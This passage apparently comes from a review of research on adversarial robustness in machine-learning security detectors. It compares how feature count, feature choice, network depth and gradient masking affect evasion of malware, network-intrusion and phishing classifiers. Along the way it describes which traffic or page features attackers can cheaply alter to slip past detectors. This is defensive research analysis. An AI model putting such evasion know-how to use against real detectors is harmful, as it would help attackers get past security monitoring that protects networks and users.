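| Lowest-ranked, larger n | 70.1% to 87.6%, averaging 82% |

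Fooling networks that used only the n highest-ranked features also took fewer additions, about 12.5 on average for n up to 1,600, compared with about 15 for the full network. Grosse and colleagues ignored values of n below 250 in this series because those networks detected malware too poorly even without an attack. They concluded that using fewer features makes attacks easier because each one has more influence on the result, and they did not recommend feature reduction as a defence.

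That explanation fits the highest-ranked features better than the lowest-ranked ones. At the low end of the ranking, n was the number of distinct mutual information values, and the researchers kept every feature that had one of those values. Many weak features shared the same values, so these networks had far more features than the networks built from the top of the ranking. They may have been vulnerable more because their features were weak than because of how many they had.

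The improvement at n = 1,700 is also uncertain, because a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. Grosse and colleagues note that misclassification rates differed strongly between similar models, and they report both 62% and 69% for full-feature networks of this design. They leave open the possibility that selecting features more carefully would improve robustness.

### Later tests with 500 features

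In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), Podschwadt and Takabi repeated the attack on a much smaller model. They cut DREBIN to 500 features, because the full list caused memory problems, and trained a network with four hidden layers. With up to 25 additions allowed, the attack evaded this network 33% of the time, a lower success rate than before. They suggest that feature selection may have left the attack with fewer features to add.

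The experiment did not include the same network trained on all the features, so it cannot separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the different network. The other dataset also counts against the explanation. It had 398 apps with 330 features each, fewer features than the reduced DREBIN list, and the same attack succeeded every time. The small number of training apps may have contributed to that result.

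Rashid and Such (2023) make a more direct comparison in an appendix to *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. For each of two datasets, they trained one neural network on all the features and another on the best 500. Their attacker knew which features were common in benign programs and added them to a malicious program in order of frequency, querying the detector after each addition.

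| Dataset | Full feature count | Evasion with all features | Evasion with 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 58,975 | 98.6% | 100% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 22,761 | 99.5% | 100% |

Rashid and Such take this as a sign that the number of features did not affect their results. The results do show that cutting the list to 500 did not protect against this attacker. But when an attack succeeds nearly every time, its success rate is a poor measure of which model is harder to fool. The test sets contained about 230 malicious programs each, so the differences amount to roughly three programs on DREBIN and one on SLEIPNIR. The number of additions needed for each evasion would be a better measure, but the appendix does not give it.

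In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), a smaller feature set chosen by hand resisted attacks much better than EMBER, a large general-purpose feature set for Windows programs. Every malicious program evaded a nearest-neighbour classifier that used EMBER, but 93.5% failed to evade one that used the hand-chosen features. With those features, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, stopped 98.5% of the attacks.

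The study attributes EMBER's weakness to fragile features that an attacker can easily exploit, but notes that EMBER's extra information also helps detection. Rashid and Such selected their 500 features by how strongly each was associated with the label, which ignores how easily an attacker can change them.

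## An intrusion detector trained on 12 to 123 features

elShehaby and Matrawy's study of May 2026 varied the number of features in small steps and attacked the resulting detectors in several ways. They used a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which gave them 123 features after encoding, and trained neural networks to separate malicious flows from benign ones.

To shorten the list, they ranked the features by analysis of variance (ANOVA), which gives high scores to features whose averages differ a lot between malicious and benign flows and whose values vary little within each class. They kept the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100 features, or all 123.

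The networks had one to five hidden layers and used ReLU, ELU or tanh as the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. ELU treats positive inputs the same way as ReLU but levels off smoothly at −1 for negative ones, while tanh squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1. Some networks also used dropout, which switched off units at random during training with a probability of one half. These options allow 180 networks. With FGSM, PGD and BIM attacks at several budgets, the study included about 2,200 experiments.

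### Detection without an attack

On unaltered traffic, the networks had F1-scores between 0.960 and 0.978 with 12 features, and all reached at least 0.995 with 30. The one-layer network missed about 54 in 1,000 malicious flows with 12 features, about 1 in 1,000 with 30, and about 1 in 5,000 with all 123.

elShehaby and Matrawy use this result to criticise a trend in their field. UNSW-NB15, an intrusion dataset from 2015, had 40-odd features, while a 2025 version of the 2018 collection has more than 300. They argue that most of the extra features add nothing to detection, slow down training and help the attacker.

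Detection with 30 features may be near-perfect partly because the dataset is easy. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, got similar scores on a corrected version of CICIDS2017, an older dataset from the same institute. They suspected that the corrections had removed some attack variants, and advised using the data with caution.

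### Attack success with longer lists

At ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the attack success rate (ASR) fell when elShehaby and Matrawy increased the number of features from 12 to 30, then rose as they added more. They attribute the fall to the heavy weights of the 12 features, and the rise to the attack having more features across which to spread its changes.

The detector misses 54 of 1,000 unaltered malicious flows, so it probably catches many others only narrowly. This fits the other explanation for the fall, thin margins. The climb is partly due to the perturbation budget, which allows a larger total change when there are more features.

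The ranking also makes it hard to attribute the climb to the number of features. Each longer list adds features with lower ANOVA scores to the shorter one, so the 123-feature detectors have more inputs than the 30-feature ones, but of lower average quality. Training several detectors, each on 30 features drawn at random from the 123, would help separate the two effects. If those detectors resisted attacks as well as the one with the top 30, the number of features would matter more than their ranking. Another test would add 93 duplicates to the top 30, which increases the number without adding weaker features.

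ANOVA also scores each feature separately. If the number of packets gets a high score, the total number of bytes probably does too, so the top 12 may contain several versions of the same measurement. Such duplication could explain the poor results with 12 features, and 12 features chosen to complement one another might do much better.

### Same length, different features

Vitorino and colleagues compared feature lists of nearly equal length. From 83 features, they took 24 that describe timing, such as the gaps between packets. They also made a separate list for each dataset by combining five selection methods. These lists had 26 features for CICIDS2017 and 22 for HIKARI, a newer dataset with encrypted traffic. They trained four kinds of decision-tree ensemble on each list.

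Their attack learns which ranges and combinations of values occur in each class, then changes malicious flows within those limits for up to 15 rounds. It does not use gradients. The table shows the share of malicious flows that normally trained models still caught after the attack.

| Model | CICIDS2017, 24 timing features | CICIDS2017, 26 selected | Improved HIKARI, 24 timing features | Improved HIKARI, 22 selected |
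|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | under 0.1% | 45.8% | under 0.1% | 5.5% |
| XGBoost | under 0.1% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 51.4% |
| LightGBM | under 0.1% | 33.3% | under 0.1% | 49.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | under 0.1% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 40.1% |

The better list was two features longer in one dataset and two shorter in the other, so the number of features cannot explain these differences. On the original version of HIKARI, models trained on either list caught less than a quarter of the malicious flows before the attack and almost none after it.

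Vitorino and colleagues warn against removing too many features, citing an earlier detector that used only four. They did not test a list that short or attack models trained on all 83 features, so their results don't show whether shortening the list improved robustness.

Limiting the input to 30 features does not protect every kind of model either. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained several models on 30 features of traffic from internet-connected devices. Changes of only ε = 0.01 cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%, while a six-layer ReLU network kept 95.5%. The features included each flow's timestamp. If the forest had learned when the staged attacks took place, a slight change to the timestamp could be enough to make it misclassify a flow.

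### Removing the features that an attack changes most

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues trained a classifier on CICIDS2017 to separate benign traffic from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target from many machines. It classified every unaltered flow correctly, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 58.57%. They then repeatedly removed the feature that FGSM had changed most and retrained the classifier. This raised accuracy under attack to as much as 78.63% without reducing accuracy on unaltered flows.

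About 52% of the flows were benign. If the attack altered only the DDoS flows and the classifier still labeled every benign flow correctly, the classifier caught about 14% of the altered flows before the reduction and about 55% after it. The results varied between the five rounds of testing, with standard deviations of 15 percentage points before the reduction and 8 after.

The best number of features depended on the attack budget, ε. At ε = 0.05, cutting the list to about 50 features cancelled the effect of the attack. At ε = 0.10, the list had to be cut to about 20, and at ε = 0.15 even 20 features did not fully cancel the effect. This fits the idea that a feature does harm when its signal is weaker than the change an attacker can make to it.

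McCarthy and colleagues conclude that fewer features make a detector more robust, but they too changed the number and the kind of features together. When they instead kept the 20 features most important to the classifier, its accuracy on unaltered flows was only about 85%. Their rule for removing features is also crude, because FGSM normally changes every feature by the same amount, ε. The changes differ in size only where the derivative is zero or a value reaches the end of its permitted range.

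### Flows that are 70% TCP

elShehaby and Matrawy's attacks change encoded categories as if they were measurements. Suppose three columns record whether a flow uses the protocol TCP, UDP or ICMP, so that a TCP flow has the values (1, 0, 0). With ε = 0.3, FGSM might turn these into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). The network can compute a score for this input, but no traffic could produce it. A real switch from TCP to UDP would change two columns by 1 each, which exceeds even a budget of 0.5.

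This affects the comparison between list lengths because encoding one categorical feature adds several columns. If many of these columns rank low, removing them would lower the ASR without making any real attack harder.

Some recent studies restrict the attack instead. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow, but keeps the protocol and other categorical features fixed and the packet and byte counts as whole numbers. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that four detectors trained on corrected CICIDS2017 data largely withstood constrained changes. However, they missed between 24% and 77% of flows from attack families absent from the training data, and tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 showed the same pattern. A low ASR on altered versions of known attacks is therefore poor evidence that a detector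 will catch new ones.

### The effect of depth

elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a detector with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU units. They found that the ASR generally rose with the number of layers, for almost every list length, budget and attack. Dropout made much less difference.

They had reported a similar effect of depth in October 2025, in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*. That study used 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested only one attack, FGSM. For comparison, they trained networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits.

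| Hidden layers | Recall on flows, no attack | Recall, ε = 0.06 | Recall, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy on digits, no attack | Accuracy on digits, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

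At ε = 0.1, the five-layer detector missed every malicious flow. Its accuracy was still 80%, because 80% of the flows were benign.

The deeper networks were also larger. The five-layer detector had about 153,000 parameters, 30 times as many as the one-layer detector. Size alone does not explain the results, because the four-layer detector had almost five times as many parameters as the three-layer one and did slightly better at ε = 0.1.

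On the digits, the deeper networks were somewhat more robust than the one-layer network. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the contrast to input dimension. They think even a shallow network is easy to attack when it takes 784 pixels as input, but one with 78 features gives an attacker little to exploit until the designer adds layers.

However, the two tasks differ in more than the number of inputs. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical flow feature but about a third of one for a typical digit pixel. The digit networks also had unusually low accuracy for this dataset before any attack.

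Comparing the two studies suggests that the number of features is only part of the explanation. In the 2025 study, the one-layer detector with 78 features lost 30% of its detections at ε = 0.1. The one-layer ReLU detector with 30 features in the 2026 study had an average ASR below 30% at ε = 0.5, a budget five times as large. Under the √d rule with a fixed margin, going from 78 features to 30 should make the required budget only 1.6 times as large. The studies also used different versions of the data and different ways of selecting features, and either may have mattered more than the number of features.

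The 2026 study also reports how much confidence each network lost under attack. The shallow networks often lost a lot without changing their decision, while the deep ones lost little even though the attacks succeeded against them more often. elShehaby and Matrawy define the loss as the fall in the probability of the correct label. This makes the deep networks' result puzzling, because a network that gave the correct label a high probability can't switch to the other label until that probability drops below one half. The result makes more sense if they measured confidence in whichever label the network gave, which would fit their description of the deep networks as confidently wrong.

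### A small detector against adversarial training

Finally, elShehaby and Matrawy compared their recommended detector, without any added defence, with adversarially trained deep networks. At ε = 0.5, the one-layer ReLU detector with 30 features had an average ASR below 0.3. Adversarially trained ReLU networks with four and five layers and all 123 features had ASRs above 0.5 and 0.6. With ELU or tanh, the deep networks' ASR came close to 1. They conclude that a simple design protects better than resource-intensive adversarial training of a vulnerable one.

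The networks in this comparison differ in depth, number of features and training, so the result does not show how much using fewer features contributed. Depth could account for much of it, since the one-layer networks were generally harder to fool. A fuller comparison would include a one-layer network with all 123 features, and would test both one-layer networks with and without adversarial training. Combining a small network with adversarial training might also work better than either alone.

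The near-total failure of the ELU and tanh networks suggests that their adversarial training did not prepare them for changes as large as half a standard deviation. Adversarial training can work much better on network data. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained the same networks on the same features with and without it. Under their strongest attack, one of their detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from machines an attacker controls) had an accuracy of 40.8% on malicious flows after normal training and 94.0% after adversarial training. But the benefit varied widely, and for one of the five network designs, adversarial training ruined detection of unaltered botnet traffic.

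### Gradient masking

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a derivative of exactly zero, so it passes no information back to an attack that is trying to work out how to change the features. ELU and tanh units have nonzero derivatives everywhere.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that a model masks its gradients when they do not point towards the nearest inputs that would fool it. Those inputs still exist, but an attack that follows the gradients fails to find them. Suppose a detector gives a malicious flow the score 1 − 5 × ReLU(t − 0.2), where t is how far the attacker raises one feature. At t = 0, the derivative is zero, so FGSM leaves the flow unchanged and fails. An attacker who tried t = 0.5 would get a score of −0.5 and evade the detector.

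Masked gradients have misled many researchers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks designed to get around the masking, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that such defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks but do not eliminate the inputs that fool the model.

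If the authors' explanation is right, the low ASR of their ReLU networks may overstate how robust they are. The low ASR would also be of little use in practice, because hiding gradients does not stop an intruder who doesn't use them, and elShehaby and Matrawy note that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder doing so.

There are reasons to doubt that zero derivatives hide much in these networks. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it leaves a feature unchanged only if that derivative is exactly zero. In a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, this would normally require every unit to be off at once. If each were off half the time, independently of the others, the chance would be 1 in 2⁶⁴. Daniely and Schacham's proof for random ReLU networks also suggests that gradients usually remain useful to an attacker. The shallow networks also lost confidence under attack,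 which shows that the attacks found useful directions even when they did not change the decision.

The output could still mask the gradient. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a standard output unit rounds the probability of an intrusion to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 17. The loss and its derivatives may then be zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to move in. An attacker can avoid this by using the gradient of the score instead of the loss. Alternatively, ReLU may have produced detectors with wider margins, in which case the robustness is real.

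### Attacks that could settle the question

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access, random sampling finds successful changes that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. elShehaby and Matrawy's results do not show the first sign, at least in confidence, which PGD and BIM generally reduced slightly more than FGSM did. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes all five checks but still relies on masked gradients.

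A more direct test would use attacks that do not depend on the ReLU network's own gradients. An attacker could alter flows to fool a tanh network with the same 30 features, then submit them to the ReLU network. An adaptive attack, designed around a particular defence, could calculate the gradient with a smooth approximation of each ReLU but keep the real network for the final decision. Athalye and colleagues used this technique against several of the defences they broke.

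Simonetto and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks had no effect on any of five botnet detectors, whose accuracy on malicious flows stayed between 95% and 98%. A search that keeps and recombines the most successful changes, without using gradients, reduced one detector's accuracy to zero and another's to 40.8%. With ten times as many rounds of search, three detectors were at or near zero, while the other two still resisted the attack. Testing with gradient attacks alone would therefore have made all five detectors look robust. Those attacks may have failed because the altered flows had to satisfy 360 constraints, and not necessarily because of gradient masking.

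A network this small can also be tested without attacks. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) uses mixed-integer programming, a method for solving optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices, to calculate how large a change a network is guaranteed to withstand. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a layer of 64 units adds at most 64 such choices. Regardless of the network's gradients, the solver either finds a change within the budget that fools the detector or proves that none exists.

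*Case Study* (2024) verified three neural-network malware detectors of different sizes. It found that when only the discrete features could change, the larger detectors were more robust as the changes grew, so smaller models do not always do better in verification.

These tests matter for the findings about the number of features as well as those about ReLU. If stronger attacks raised the ASR by the same amount at every feature count, 30 would remain the best of the six counts that elShehaby and Matrawy tried. But the dip in ASR at 30 could shrink or disappear if the 30-feature networks masked their gradients more than the others.

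## Which features an attacker can really change

The attacks on the 12- to 123-feature detectors could move every feature by up to ε, independently of the others. A real attacker changes packets, files or web pages, and the features change as a result, so the attacker usually has far fewer independent choices than the detector has features.

### One edit, several features

The example flow from the start had 40 forward packets with a mean size of 500 bytes and lasted 12 seconds. If the attacker pads every forward packet with 100 meaningless bytes, that single choice changes five features. The mean size rises to 600 bytes, the total from 20,000 to 24,000 bytes, and the forward rate from 1,667 to 2,000 bytes per second. The sizes of the smallest and largest packets each grow by 100 bytes.

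Whether this helps the attacker depends on the weights. Suppose the padding raises both the mean size and the total by half a standard deviation. If a linear detector gives the mean a weight of +1 and the total a weight of −1, the score stays the same. FGSM with ε = 0.5 would instead lower the mean and raise the total, which would reduce the score by 1. No flow of 40 packets can change in that way, because the total is always 40 times the mean. If both weights were −1, the padding would reduce the score by 1, as FGSM would.

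Suppose the attacker can make m independent kinds of edit, and a matrix J lists how much each one changes each feature. Small edits of sizes z = (z₁, …, z_m) then change a linear score with weights w by w·Jz. The attacker can choose only m numbers, however many features the detector uses.

The protocol and the purpose of the attack impose further limits. A client can't directly choose the size of the server's replies. Changing the destination port sends the traffic to a different service, and adding long delays to a flood of requests may stop it from overwhelming its target. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, summarises the usual classification of such limits, which comes from Pierazzi and colleagues. A realistic attack may use only the edits available to the attacker, and the edited object must still work as intended, survive the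 detector's preprocessing and look plausible. Features that these edits change unintentionally are called side-effect features. According to the paper, these limits explain why success rates measured on feature vectors systematically overstate what attackers can achieve.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) measured how often altered vectors contain inconsistent values. Their detector used 49 features of UNSW-NB15 flows, 24 about timing and 25 about volume, and caught 4,788 denial-of-service flows before the attack. They then used FGSM and PGD to change each feature by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the altered vectors satisfied eight relations that hold in real flows. For example, the mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, and two fields that both record total bytes must agree.

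| Features changed | Attack | Flows that evaded detection | Evasions that broke a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | over 99.9% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 99.8% |

When the researchers changed the packets themselves and extracted the features again, no flow broke any of the relations.

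The low figure for timing under FGSM is weak evidence that those changes were realistic. Seven of the eight relations concern bytes and packet sizes, and the eighth only requires backward features to be zero when the server sent nothing. No test checked, for instance, whether the mean gap between packets lay between the shortest and the longest. A broken relation also rules out only one particular vector. A similar vector that satisfies all the relations might still evade the detector, and Espindola and colleagues did not report how often the changed packets evaded it.

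### Controlling part of the input

An attacker who can change only some features may not need many. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how attack success depends on the share of inputs the attacker controls. They tested networks for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs (150,528 values each). For each image, they ran PGD on only a random subset of the values, with many combinations of budget and subset size.

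For L∞ and L2 attacks, success depended almost entirely on a single quantity:

ε × (k/d)^(1/q)

Here k is the number of inputs the attacker controls, d is the total number of inputs, and 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. For an L∞ budget, q is 1, so an attacker who controls 50 of 500 inputs needs ten times the budget of one who controls all 500. For an L2 budget, q is 2, and the same attacker needs only about 3.2 times as much.

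Godfrey and colleagues derive the same formula for a linear model. An attacker limited to certain features can shift the score by ε times the q-norm of those features' weights, which is the q-th root of the sum of |wᵢ|^q. If the attacker controls k features chosen at random, this sum averages k/d of its value over all d features. The average shift is therefore (k/d)^(1/q) times the shift with all features, exactly for L∞ budgets and approximately for L2. The argument fails for L1 budgets, where only the largest weight among the controlled features matters, and the formula also fit the experiments less well in that case.

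The paper reports that attack success fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs. But its formula implies that no fixed share is safe or unsafe in itself, because a larger budget makes up for a smaller share. Ordinary image networks fail under tiny changes, so a typical budget is much larger than an attacker needs. An intrusion detector that an attacker can only just fool by changing every feature might withstand the attack if the attacker lost control of even a few.

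The random choice of inputs also matters more for detectors than for images. The three-feature detector from the start has weights of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. An attacker who controls one feature controls a third of the inputs, but the effect on the score depends on which feature it is. Controlling only the packet count lets the attacker shift the score half as far as controlling all three features would, while controlling only the duration lets the attacker shift it a quarter as far.

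Combining this formula with the √d rule suggests that a longer feature list can make a detector safer. If each of d weights has size 1/√d and the attacker controls k features, an L∞ attack of size ε can shift the score by at most εk/√d. With 20 controllable features out of 40, this is about 3.2ε. Adding 120 features that the attacker can't change halves the maximum shift to about 1.6ε, which makes the detector harder to fool if the margin stays the same.

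In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras attacked three neural networks that detect intrusions using 65 features from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. The attacks could change only 22 of these features, which the researchers describe as time-based, though they also include average byte and packet counts. Each of the 22 could change by at most 20%, and the altered means, standard deviations and extremes had to remain consistent with one another.

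In one study of five black-box attacks on 50,000 malicious flows, the best attacks evaded detection 35.7% of the time. Against a network that applied convolutional filters to the features, no attack succeeded more than 21.9% of the time. The most efficient attack needed about 360 queries per successful evasion on average, while others needed tens of thousands.

The results varied widely by type of traffic. One kind of slow denial-of-service attack evaded the simplest network 99% of the time but never evaded the convolutional network. Floods from the Hulk tool almost never evaded any of the three networks.

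Controlling a third of the features was therefore enough to evade the detectors fairly often, but these attacks also changed feature vectors rather than packets. The 22 features the attacks could change included the gaps between forward packets. The packets per second and the gaps across the whole flow normally change with those gaps, but Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras left them fixed, so some of the successful vectors may not correspond to any real flow.

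### A score for each feature

If features differ so much in how easily an attacker can change them, a designer could remove the easy ones instead of just reducing the number of features. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) propose a score for this purpose, which combines five parts and ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that an attacker can hardly change the feature without breaking the connection or the attack.

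| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and similar fields, otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 for 255 or more |
| Correlated features | 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2ᶜ, where c is their number |
| Access | 0 if the attacker can't reach the feature, 0.5 if only through several other features, otherwise 1 |
| Scope | 0.5 if changing it means altering the whole flow, as for a mean, otherwise 1 |

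A feature's total score is the fifth root of the product of its five parts, so it is zero if any part is zero. Suppose the longest gap between forward packets is correlated with three other features. Its correlation part is then 0.5625, and if its other parts are 1, its total is 0.89. elShehaby and Matrawy class a feature as highly perturbable if it scores at least 0.87, which is roughly the score of a feature with one part at 0.5 and the rest at 1. In the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, 31 of the 88 features are highly perturbable, 19 are in the middle class and 38 score zero.

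Some of these values are debatable. If the mean forward packet size also has three correlated features, it scores only 0.78 because changing a mean involves the whole flow, even though a short program can pad every packet. The correlation part of the score assumes that correlated features hinder the attacker, since the model's gradient may call for changing them in opposite directions. But as the padding example shows, they can also help the attacker when their weights have the same sign. Experts should adjust the thresholds for their own networks, according to elShehaby and Matrawy.

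A designer can use the score in three ways. The first is to drop the easily changed features and train a new model. The second is to keep the input the same length but replace those features with a neutral value, such as their average, during both training and deployment. The third and quickest is to mask the features only during deployment, which requires no retraining.

With only the zero-scoring features, four kinds of model trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 kept F1-scores of at least 0.998, and a neural network's F1-score on UNSW-NB15 fell only from 0.956 to 0.954. Masking features in both training and use worked about equally well, but masking them only in use was riskier. On a collection of real malware traffic, it cut a support vector machine's F1-score from 0.99 to 0.44, because the model had learned to rely on features that were now constant. Adjusting the model's output and threshold raised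 its F1-score on malicious traffic to 0.82.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested evasion on the malware traffic with an attack that adds random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the detector. Before the defence, it evaded the support vector machine 22.5% of the time over TCP and 39.4% over UDP. It evaded a convolutional network 38.4% of the time over UDP and had no success against the other two models. All three versions of the defence reduced every rate to zero. On UNSW-NB15, two attacks that respected some network constraints had success rates of 19.79% and 59.70%, and masking reduced both to zero. Adversarial training reduced them to 0.81% and 3.89%.

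The zeros for the padding attack are weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that only adds bytes to packets can't affect a detector that ignores every feature the padding changes. The test confirms that the score identified those features, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe. elShehaby and Matrawy also assume that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses. A harder test would give the attacker the list and let them look for any workable edit that changes one of those features.

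Sheatsley and colleagues reported earlier that changing just five randomly selected features was enough for attacks on intrusion detectors to succeed 50% of the time. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their defence is meant to minimise the number of changeable features, not the total number. They add that the earlier attack changed feature values without satisfying all the constraints of real traffic.

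### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

The perturb-ability score measures how feasible a change is. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each edit a cost and calculates the lowest-cost way to evade a detector.

One study used the UCI Phishing Websites dataset, which describes 11,055 sites by 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if neutral and +1 if legitimate. The attacker can only raise these values, which means removing signs of phishing. One cost unit is a change that a phishing site's operator can make within a day.

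| Kind of feature | Examples | Cost of −1 to 0, or 0 to +1 | Cost of −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | length of the domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 |

Under a stricter set of costs, an attacker cannot raise an infrastructure feature to +1, because most phishing campaigns end long before a new domain could build up a history. Allagan and colleagues cite a measured median campaign length of under 21 hours.

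The search for the lowest-cost evasion keeps a queue of altered versions of a site, ordered by total cost. It takes the lowest-cost version from the queue and runs the classifier on it. If the label is "phishing", the search adds every version that is one edit further on to the queue. Otherwise it stops. Because costs are never negative and the search always takes the lowest-cost version next, the first version classified as legitimate is the lowest-cost evasion. The search ends without a result if the total cost exceeds 18.

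The researchers compared logistic regression with three ensembles of decision trees: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost. With all 30 features, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. For 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected, the median cost of evasion was 2 for every model, and every site could evade detection within the budget. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries and a simpler search raised the share of sites still detected at a cost of 2 by at most 8 percentage points.

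Each model's three most edited features also accounted for most of its edits, between 82% and 96% depending on the model. Under the stricter costs, the lowest figure was 78%. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three features were the links on the page, the certificate and the address that forms send their data to. The other 27 features rarely figured in the lowest-cost attack.

### The cost floor

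Allagan and colleagues explain the similar results with a proposition about a cost floor. Let c_min be the cost of the lowest-cost single edit. Suppose one edit of cost c_min is enough to evade a classifier for a share α of the phishing sites it detects. Then at least a share α of the detected sites have a minimum evasion cost of c_min or less. If α is at least one half, the median minimum evasion cost is also at most c_min.

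For each of these sites, the single edit evades detection at a cost of c_min, so the site's minimum evasion cost is at most c_min. These sites make up a share α of all detected sites, so at least that share has a minimum cost of c_min or less. If α is one half or more, the median minimum cost is also at most c_min.

The type of model does not appear in the proposition, but Allagan and colleagues' conclusion that a better architecture can't raise the floor holds only if α stays the same, and α depends on the classifier. A model with zero weight on all the low-cost features would have an α of zero. The proposition also doesn't explain the median of 2. With all 30 features, the minimum edit cost is 1, but only 31% of sites could get through at that cost, too few to determine the median. The stronger evidence is that, in the experiments, four quite different models trained in the ordinary way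 all relied heavily on low-cost features.

The results for shorter lists show why the choice of features matters more than their number.

| Features | Costs | Accuracy | Median cost of evasion | Sites that could not evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | standard | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | none |
| All 30 | strict | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | none |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | standard | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | none |
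| 8, mostly infrastructure | strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 17–19% for the ensembles, none for logistic regression |
| 7, surface only | standard | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | none |

The eight-feature list contained mostly features that are hard to change, but it also kept the certificate, which phishers can now get for free within a day. In at least 97% of the lowest-cost evasions, the first edit was to the certificate, so removing 22 features left the median cost at 2.

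Under the stricter costs, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three ensembles. Their certificates already looked legitimate, so the attacker had no low-cost edit left to make there, and the high-cost edits were blocked. For the sites that could still evade the ensembles, the median cost remained 2. Every site could still evade the logistic regression, which suggests that its linear boundary left other ways to evade it.

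Allagan and colleagues also found a limited effect when they reclassified the certificate as an intermediate feature, which is harder to change than a surface feature. The median cost rose to 3 for the eight-feature list but stayed at 2 for the full list, where attackers could change other surface features instead. All six lists they examined included features that are easy to change, so the study does not show how well a list without them would resist evasion or how much accuracy it would lose.

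The dataset dates from 2015, and Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks newer signals such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. They also estimated the costs themselves. Doubling the cost of surface edits doubled the median to 4, so only the comparison between models and lists is meaningful, not the median itself. A real attacker could do more than theirs, such as adding harmless content to a page, which could only lower the cost of evasion.

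### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The phishing attacker in this study doesn't need gradients, and there is little evidence that real attackers use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient-based attacks. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

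In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were also the last to submit, so using few queries did not mean taking little time. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to count human effort among the resources an attack requires. They reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, and only three gave any cost in money.

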